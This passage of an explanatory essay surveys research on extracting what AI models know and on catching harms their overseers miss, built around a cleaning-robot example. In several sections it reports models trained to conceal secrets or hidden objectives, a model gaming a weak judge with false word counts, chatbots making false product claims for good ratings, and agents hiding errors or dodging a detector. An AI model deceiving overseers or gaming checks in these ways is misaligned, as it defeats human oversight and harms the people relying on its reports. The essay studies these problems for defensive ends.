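In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data instead. Their system would treat most text as a record of what somebody claimed, and reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. It could then assign separate probabilities to "the supervisor says the air is safe" and "the air is safe". If this worked, honesty and imitation would no longer do equally well in training, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply. But the paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve without giving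 an algorithm for it, and Friedl and colleagues say their results cover an earlier version of the design.

### What the cleaning robot might know

Even a perfect solution to ELK would reveal only what the agent believes. The table shows how the two kinds of reporter would answer if solvent B's vapour were harmful and the supervisor, who had never suspected it, asked about it.

| What the robot knows | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
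|---|---|---|
| It has inferred the vapour from the ingredients | "Harmful" | "Harmless" |
| It has the ingredients but has not worked out what they imply | "Harmless" | "Harmless" |
| It has no evidence about the air | "Harmless" | "Harmless" |

**The robot has inferred the harm.** It may still use solvent B, because its objective gives no weight to the air. The supervisor could stop it if she asked a suitable question and got an honest answer. She could ask whether the cleaning will make anybody ill without having thought of vapour, just as the owner of the vault can ask whether the camera shows what is really happening without knowing how anyone might tamper with it. Asking whether the consequences will be good would cover more harms, but Christiano and colleagues consider such questions far outside the problem they are trying to solve, which they limit to questions with a clear meaning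 and an unambiguous answer.

**The robot has the evidence but has not drawn the inference.** Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents make the best possible use of what they know. A real robot might have read the label and learned some chemistry without combining the two. It could then honestly answer "harmless", and the supervisor would have to get it to think further.

She could do this by breaking the question into parts. Suppose the robot says at first that there is a 5% chance of harmful vapour. When she asks about the steps separately, it gives a 40% chance that two of the ingredients react, a 70% chance of harmful vapour if they do, and a 3% chance if they don't. Together these imply

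0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.30

The robot's answers are inconsistent, and the gap between 5% and 30% suggests that it had not combined what it knew. The supervisor may not know which steps to ask about. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a second component proposes intermediate statements of this kind, and the predictor estimates their probabilities.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven language models for this kind of inconsistency. The models had to infer a hidden fact from records, such as which of three faults a machine had, and they answered the overall question and its parts separately. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one combined from the parts by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent and remained so when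 Potash reworded the questions.

In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the inconsistency did not show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's combined answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error. A model can also be consistent and wrong, for example if it underestimates every step.

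If the robot has no evidence of the harm, questioning cannot reveal it, and the honest reporter is as wrong as the evaluation simulator. The vault is different because the tampering affects the video that the predictor has to forecast. Ignoring the tampering would make the forecasts worse, so training favours predictors that represent it. If the vapour affects nothing that the robot has to predict, training does not favour representing it. Bengio and colleagues likewise exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data from their safety argument, and their guarantees are relative to what the data support.

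Questions could still help the supervisor discover that the robot is ignorant. If she asks what evidence it has for its answer about the air, an honest robot would reply that it has no measurements. She would then know that "harmless" was only a default assumption and that somebody should test the air.

### Why overseers should ask for probabilities

Suppose the robot infers from the ingredients that there is a 30% chance solvent B's vapour is harmful. Its honest best guess is "harmless", since that is 70% likely. If the supervisor acts on this answer, she will use solvent B. But the expected harm from the vapour is 0.3 × 10 = 3, more than the harm of 1 from solvent A's streaks.

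The robot's best guess changes to "harmful" only when the probability of harm passes 50%, but solvent A is the better choice above 10%. Between 10% and 50%, an honest yes-or-no answer leads the supervisor to the wrong solvent. If the possible harm were 100, she should switch at 1%, so the range would be wider. She should therefore ask how likely the harm is and how bad it could be.

A best guess also depends on how the question groups the possible outcomes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance of no harm, a 30% chance of mild harm and a 30% chance of severe harm. If the supervisor asks whether there will be any harm, the honest answer is "yes", but if she asks whether the harm will be absent, mild or severe, the honest answer is "absent". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone asking about an uncertain fact could want a probability or an expected value instead of a best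 guess, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

Developers can reward accurate probabilities. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a loss, which the agent tries to minimise, for an answer together with a stated confidence c:

loss = −correct + (c − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the robot believes that "harmless" has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.7 has an expected loss of −0.49. Claiming complete certainty has a higher expected loss of −0.40, so the robot does worse if it exaggerates its confidence.

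But calculating this loss requires someone to know the right answer. If the supervisor's verdict is used instead, the robot learns to report how likely she is to agree with its answer. Because she has never suspected the vapour, the robot would call it harmless with near certainty. Asking for probabilities gets more information from an agent that is already honest, but it does not make an agent honest.

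An honestly reported average can also hide disagreement between theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare an AI system's possible theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote would ignore that member whenever most of the others disagreed with it. They propose using the harm estimate of a cautious but plausible theory instead. To find it, they multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts and choose the theory with the largest product.

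Suppose one theory is 70% plausible and predicts a 2% chance of harm, while a second is 30% plausible and predicts a 90% chance. Multiplying each theory's plausibility by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.014 and 0.27, so the system reports the second theory's 90%, although the plausibility-weighted average is about 28%. If the second theory were only 1% plausible and the first 99%, the products would be about 0.020 and 0.009, and the system would report 2%.

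They prove that, given enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the system gives the true theory some probability from the start, so it does not cover a harm the system has never considered. It also assumes that different theories predict different observations, so it does not cover the earlier pair of worlds in which a harmful and a harmless vapour look the same.

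### When somebody lacks the concept

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. This excludes a robot with no variable for the air in a room. If its supervisor insisted on a yes-or-no answer about the air, the robot's answer would express no belief, so it would be neither honest nor dishonest. Friedl and colleagues leave open what honesty would mean in such a case.

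A difference in vocabulary is less serious. A robot that represents the concentration of each chemical in the air may have no single quantity for "harmful vapour", but a reporter could calculate one from those concentrations, just as the direct translator locates the diamond from a list of points in space.

People may also lack a concept that the AI system has. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI system that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the researchers would want the system to confirm that miasma was present, because a virus causes the pattern of illness that the overseers attribute to miasma. If somebody had poisoned the guests, the system should deny that miasma was present. The researchers do not require the system to teach anyone about viruses, and they accept that important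 events may occur that people cannot ask about.

So even a complete solution to their version of ELK could still fail to reveal some unseen harms. A supervisor with no concept of vapour can still ask whether the staff will fall ill. But a robot that represents the vapour and has never connected it with illness can honestly answer "no".

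## How well do current methods extract what a model knows?

A robot that has inferred a harm from the label on a bottle could warn its supervisor if she had a reliable way to extract that information. Researchers have tried to extract what language models know by reading a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes its input) or by changing how the model answers. They need the right answers to score a method, so they always know the facts they hide from a simulated overseer.

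### Looking for truth inside a network

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trace one influential kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), to 2022 work by Burns and others. The network processes each statement twice, once marked as true and once as false. The probe then learns to give the two versions probabilities that add up to about 1 and are not both close to 0.5, such as 0.9 and 0.1. This training doesn't require labels for which statements are true.

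Properties other than truth can also meet CCS's conditions. A supervisor who agrees that the air is safe will disagree that it is unsafe, so a probe that tracks her opinion would meet them just as well. In 2023, Farquhar and others showed that CCS can fail this way, producing a probe that sorts statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy questions with known answers. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning, which was more prominent in the model's activations. They also tested the methods with training sets in which nearly every example was harmless, and with questions that had no definite answer. No method reliably handled any of these difficulties.

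### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that had the right answer but did not always give it. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the mistaken rule counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. They used 12 sets of questions and eight base models.

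The hardest test applied probes trained on Alice's easiest questions to Bob's hardest ones. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. CCS's main attraction is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer, but it recovered only 15% of the difference when trained on all the questions, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy ones.

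The researchers also fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and used it to flag unusual activations. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, although it was fitted without any examples from Bob. This could help overseers catch a model whose answer contradicts information it holds. But a robot with no information about vapour would process solvent B like any other bottle, so there would be nothing unusual to flag.

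### Sensors that agree and are wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the experiments closest to the problem of faulty sensors. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs, a rock of the same hardness replaces the diamond, and other lines of code falsify the shine and the description. A detector has to distinguish these programs from ones where the diamond is safe.

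One method uses disagreements between measurements. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. A probe can be trained on such cases to detect interference, then applied to cases where all three measurements agree. This was one of four methods that beat simple baselines on the vault programs, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close the four came to a probe trained on the true answers. On stories about AI systems that might fake their profits, the same method did best of the four but far worse than the probe trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect.

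Another dataset resembles the solvent problem more closely because faulty code can pass its tests without anyone interfering. In one example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number. It passes because the tests check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method did much better than the baselines on this dataset. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task being difficult for the models they used.

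In the vault and function examples, the model receives the whole program, so it can in principle work out what went wrong. The method based on disagreements also depends on interference sometimes failing. If no measurement responds to vapour, the measurements will never disagree about it.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

More recent experiments use models that conceal something. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction, such as replying in Polish, without revealing the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a man or a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. In the baseline condition,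 the auditor saw only a question and the model's answer.

In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's next message. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

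Activation-based techniques also improved on the baseline in most settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. An overseer who examines those activations may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know it.

Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the models without any unrelated conversations, which left patterns in the activations that made the secret word much easier to detect. They later added ten times as much unrelated material. The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, a hint that a supervisor who has never thought of vapour would not have. Once the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender, it had only two answers to choose from.

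A model with no secret might still finish the sentence "My secret is:" with something plausible. To check for such false leads, Cywiński and colleagues applied the activation-based techniques to the original models, which had not learned the secrets. The results did not help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode. This comparison is a good way to separate knowledge from guesswork, but it requires a second copy of the model that is known to lack the knowledge.

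*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models that were already censored instead of planting secrets in them. Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics. The Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers collected 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an uncensored model and checked with another.

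The model answered truthfully more often when the researchers presented a question as plain text to continue instead of as a chat. Showing it examples of its own truthful answers also helped, as did training it to be honest about unrelated topics, but no technique eliminated false answers. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

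The occasional correct answers are good evidence that the models have some of the suppressed knowledge. They are less informative about facts that never appear, because a model's answers look the same whether it lacks such a fact or is withholding it more successfully.

### Asking a second model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train one to answer questions about the instructions a model had received and to predict the text before or after a set of activations. They applied it to the models of Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique based on activations. For the secret word, the figures were 21% and 4%.

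They also tested facts that they had trained into the models and left out of the prompt. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. For the openly available models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an oracle without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

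The openly available models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them open questions directly. When the researchers rephrased these as yes-or-no questions, accuracy dropped almost to chance. Whether a model appears to know something can therefore depend on the wording of the question.

The oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case its answer adds nothing to what a person could learn from the same text. An oracle can also fail to put into words a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular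 concepts after further training. If an oracle found no sign of vapour in the robot's activations, the supervisor would not know whether the robot or the oracle had missed it.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to volunteer information. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), models learned to admit factual errors they had just made. They then became more likely to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure from the prompt to conceal them.

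*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method developed at OpenAI. After a model answers, it writes a confession that states what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A second model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

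They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. If false confessions fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. An admission is also easy to check because the model can point to the fault.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of a set length, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count was. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to such failures almost every time. This is encouraging because nobody had to give the judge the correct answers.

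The argument is less convincing for faults the judge is unlikely to notice. A confession that leaves something out can be as hard to check as the original answer. If the judge has a 1% chance of noticing an omission and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong, the model does better by leaving the fault out.

Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had done so out of confusion than when they had done so deliberately. They also acknowledge that a confession may not cover questions that nobody knew to ask. After using solvent B, an honest robot could report that it had followed every instruction and left no streaks, without mentioning any side effect it could not observe.

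### Telling a model how good its evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues report two small experiments on whether a model can extrapolate from labelled evaluators to a better one.

In the first, researchers trained a model on political texts that all leaned to one side, each labeled with its slant. They then gave it the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. Its answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. By this measure, the labels prevented a little under half of the damage from the biased texts.

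In the second, a model had to say whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. The number s represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the model saw the value of s in the label. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the final test used a label of 0.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
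|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels don't show how widely the training runs differed. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it continued to agree with users too readily.

This was also a fairly easy test of extrapolation. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by correcting the user than by agreeing, so the training data showed what a stricter evaluator would reward. In the vapour case, every evaluator in training prefers solvent B, so a model could follow the label "ideal evaluator" only by using what it had learned elsewhere about solvents and health.

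### Do these methods recognise ignorance?

The experiments differ in where the model got its knowledge and in how the researchers established that it had any.

| Experiment | Source of the knowledge | Evidence that the model had it |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Ordinary training, plus correct answers for Alice | It answered correctly for Alice |
| Roger and colleagues | The text in the model's input | A probe trained on the true answers could often find it |
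| Cywiński and colleagues | Extra training or an encoded instruction | It did well on tasks that required the secret |
| Casademunt and colleagues | The developers' ordinary training | It sometimes answered correctly |
| Karvonen and colleagues, invented people | Extra training | It usually answered open questions correctly |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, addition | Ordinary training | The sums were very easy |

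In each case, the researchers had the correct answers or another model they trusted to supply them. None of these studies tested a fact about the world that was missing from both the model's input and what it had learned in training.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test. Its method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. It extracted the model's ability to infer an author's gender, which people mostly cannot do. Given two blog posts, the trained model picked the one written by a man 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

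The researchers then made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing. The method produced labels in both experiments, and the researchers could measure the difference in accuracy because they had the right answers. The poem experiment is also an imperfect match for the cleaning robot, because the model could read the word "sun" but had no way of knowing that anybody cared about it, whereas the robot can't observe the vapour.

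Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods give less confident answers when there is nothing to find. They mixed political opinions with solutions to maths problems. The opinions should score midway between true and false, but no method reliably scored them that way. Because opinions have no correct answer, the test does not show how a method would treat a fact that the model had no way of knowing.

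A model can also register something without being able to report it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 models while the models were writing them. After the change, the text was less predictable to every model, but almost none could report what had happened. When a model mentioned the anomaly, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or a joke.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes this situation from true ignorance. The researchers change a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. They also train a probe to look for the change, and exclude from the main analysis any place where the probe does little better than chance, because a model's failure to report a change there would be uninformative. To check that the test works, they used a model trained to report such changes, which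 detected all 100 changes and raised no false alarms in 100 runs without one.

A similar check could in principle show whether a robot's activations contain any information about vapour. But to train the probe, the researchers had to know which runs contained a change. For the robot, somebody would have to record its activations in rooms with and without vapour, using a gas detector to tell which were which.

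## What else can bring an unseen harm to light?

Questioning a robot, or reading its activations, can reveal only what the robot has registered. If neither the robot nor its supervisor knows about the vapour from solvent B, the information has to come from another source, such as a gas detector, a cleaner who falls ill, or a check on the effects a month later.

### Feedback after the outcome

People usually rate an AI system's advice before they know how it turned out. A shop's chatbot may therefore get a good rating by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. *RLHS* proposes collecting the rating after the customer has found out, when the false claim no longer raises it.

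Letting people suffer real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated the consequences. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot and chose one of three products or none. Another language model, the world model, then revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and the simulated customer rated the chatbot. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

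A chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an almost perfect average rating, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating fell to 0.41 and the true utility rose to 0.18. The researchers then tested another pair of trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
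| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide, since people liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

How long an evaluator has to wait depends on how much later events matter. If she sees N steps of consequences, what she hasn't seen can change the difference in return between two options by at most

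γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. With γ = 0.999, it is still about 1,900 after 50 steps. Hindsight therefore offers little assurance about a disease that takes decades to develop, unless the evaluator cares much less about distant harms.

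In the shop experiments, the agent could observe the harm because the chatbot could read the products' true features. Nobody in the solvent example has comparable information about the solvent. Real hindsight would help if the cleaners developed headaches before the supervisor gave her rating. Simulated hindsight would help only if the world model connected the solvent's ingredients with illness.

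*RLHS* argues that errors in the world model are less dangerous than errors in a customer's expectations, because the chatbot's words don't influence the simulated outcome. Consistent with this, true utility was still positive, at 0.12, when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes. But a simulator that always leaves out illness will make the same mistake every time the robot uses solvent B, and the robot will learn to use solvent B without having to mislead anyone.

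Developers also need to train the simulator in a way that keeps its probabilities accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that estimates how likely a robot's push is to cause various hazards. Its hazard estimates were initially off by 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, and the model began to block safe pushes. Training on outcomes instead moved at most 1.4 points.

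### A few full inspections among many cheap ones

Looking at a floor takes almost no effort, while measuring the air requires equipment and time. A supervisor with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to do. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice for language models that classify text. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small, error-prone model at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

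| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A budget of $65 buys too few correct labels to train the model well, so it is better spent entirely on cheap ones. With $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. Once the model has learned what it can from the cheap labels, the remaining money is better spent on correct labels, which fix the mistakes in what it learned. With a large enough budget, the cheap labels are unnecessary.

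These results depend on cheap labels that are right more than half the time. A look at the floor always makes solvent B seem better, so buying more looks would only strengthen the robot's preference for it. About 32% of the comparisons would have to come from full inspections before ordinary training switched the robot to solvent A, the same share as with supervisors who know about the vapour. It would be cheaper to use the full inspections to correct the other comparisons. Every use of solvent B gives off vapour, so a single air measurement could reveal the harm of 10, and the developer could subtract 10 from every rating of solvent B.

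Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the cases where the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference that may be due to chance. The method would probably not direct an inspector to solvent B, because the robot would be certain about the solvent after thousands of approvals based on looking at the floor.

### How many audits are enough?

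A single measurement will probably miss a harm that occurs only occasionally. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance that n random audits catch at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm occurs in 1% of cleanings, 100 audits have a 63% chance of catching at least one case, and 300 audits have a 95% chance. For a harm that occurs with frequency p, an auditor needs at least ln α / ln(1 − p) audits to keep the chance of missing every case at or below α. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies this formula to AI research agents. Ruling out an event that occurs in 5% of episodes, with a 1% risk of error, takes 90 episodes without a case. The paper's protocol used 96 episodes, which would have only a 62% chance of catching an event that occurs in 1% of episodes.

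The formula requires the audits to be independent. If vapour forms only in humid weather, 300 audits in one dry week provide little more evidence than one.

The calculation also assumes that an audit always recognises the harm. If the gas detector responds to only a fifth of harmful vapours, the share of audits expected to reveal harm falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 300 audits have a 45% chance of catching at least one case. If the auditor inspects the floor instead of the air, the chance is zero regardless of the number of audits.

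Tax authorities have had this problem on a large scale. Random audits detect extremely little evasion among the richest 0.1% of Americans, according to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) used evidence from other enforcement programmes to show that these audits miss evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxable as their owners' income. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their true income, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that the audits had not detected. Their model also suggests that high audit rates at the top encourage people to pay for better concealment.

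When only a few extra test runs are possible, choosing them at random isn't always best. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) directs them to situations that an agent often encounters but that existing logs cover poorly. In a simulated grid, adding these runs gave a far more accurate estimate of the agent's performance than using the logs alone. But if the logs included a thousand cleanings with solvent B, they would seem to cover it well even if nobody had measured the air during any of them, so the method might not select it for extra runs.

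Auditors can also examine the overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that people responsible for AI-written research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. If a quarter of all projects would fail this test, 17 independent audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. An audit might reveal that nobody can say what is in solvent B, which would be a reason to find out. It would not detect a harm that even well-informed people don't know about.

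### Early signs of a delayed harm

If solvent B causes illness after ten years, the supervisor needs something she can measure sooner. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early indicators into a prediction of the later outcome. They use two sets of data. A trial shows how a treatment changes the indicators, and older records show how the indicators relate to the outcome. In the simplest version, the estimated effect is

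sum over indicators of (effect on the indicator) × (its weight in predicting the outcome)

Suppose a trial finds that solvent B causes 2 extra headaches and 1 extra day of coughing per month. In older health records, each monthly headache predicts 0.5 extra sick days per year a decade later, and each day of coughing predicts 1.5. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5 extra sick days per year. The estimate is valid under three conditions:

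- **Unconfoundedness:** After taking account of known differences between the cleaners, who gets which solvent must be unrelated to their health. Assigning the solvents at random achieves this.
- **Surrogacy:** Once the indicators and those known differences are taken into account, knowing which solvent a cleaner used must not improve the prediction of later illness. If the vapour also damages the liver without causing headaches or coughing, the estimate misses that damage.
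- **Comparability:** Cleaners in the trial must have the same risk of later illness as people in the older records with the same symptoms and background.

The two sets of data cannot test surrogacy, because the trial has no data on later illness and the older records have none on the solvent. Hidden causes can also distort the results. For example, people who work long hours may have more headaches and more illness, in which case the records would exaggerate how well headaches predict illness. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such confounding can even hide a reversal, in which an early measure improves while the later outcome gets worse.

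Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters were enough to come close to the true long-term effect. This is good evidence that the method works for job training, but they could check the prediction only because the nine-year results already existed.

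Online companies constantly rely on early indicators. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought that effects rarely change from good to bad over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, for instance, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the exceptions can matter. When Facebook stopped using some measures of content quality for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

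An indicator can also stop working once someone tries to improve its value. One participant described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends notifications every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before. Similarly, a robot penalized for reported headaches might learn to clean just before the weekend, when nobody is there to report them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

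### Reports from people affected

Reports from the people affected are particularly useful for harms that the overseers never considered. Inspections, audits and indicators only cover what somebody has decided to measure, but a cleaner with a headache can complain even if nobody has thought that vapour might be the cause.

Developers can use some complaints directly in training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats users' follow-up messages as evidence about the previous reply. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and then has to repeat the instruction, the model reassesses its reply in light of the complaint, and words that now look less likely count against the reply. This works quickly because the user can see the mistake, whereas a cleaner with a headache may not connect it with the solvent.

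Collecting reports from many places can reveal a pattern that no single building would show. Suppose a building has five cleaners and solvent B raises their yearly risk of an illness from 2% to 3%. The expected number of cases per year rises from 0.1 to 0.15, which nobody would notice. Among 10,000 cleaners, it rises from 200 to 300, far more than chance would explain. But a database can reveal this increase only if it records which solvent each cleaner used and includes a similar group that used something else. A plain list of incidents lacks both the number of people exposed and a comparison group.

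Incident databases also miss harms that nobody notices, just as the Philadelphia police at first overlooked the false tip in their own records. The databases therefore overrepresent harms that are sudden, visible and easy to trace. A database without complaints about solvent B would be weak evidence that the solvent is safe.

### When an assistant changes what people see

New observations are less useful if the agent can influence them. Suppose the supervisor puts a gas detector by the door and objects whenever the reading is high. Ordinary training may then favour using solvent B only at the far end of the room. This can happen even if the robot doesn't know what the detector measures, because some routes bring fewer objections.

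That robot is pursuing good ratings, but in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants would ever reduce what she sees. In an assistance game, both receive the same reward, but only the human knows her preferences. An action interferes with her observations if another action would give her more information while having the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

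An assistant that sees only what the human sees never needs to interfere. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA on a computer that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the agent in Lang and colleagues' example, which learned in training to hide them.

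The result changes if the assistant knows something the human doesn't and can't tell her. Suppose she sees five available versions of CUDA, two of which are compatible with her other software. If she picks at random, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant knows which two are compatible, it can hide the other three so that she always succeeds. If she knows how the assistant chose what to hide, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

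Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything for this reason if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They still expect such interference to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people can misunderstand them.

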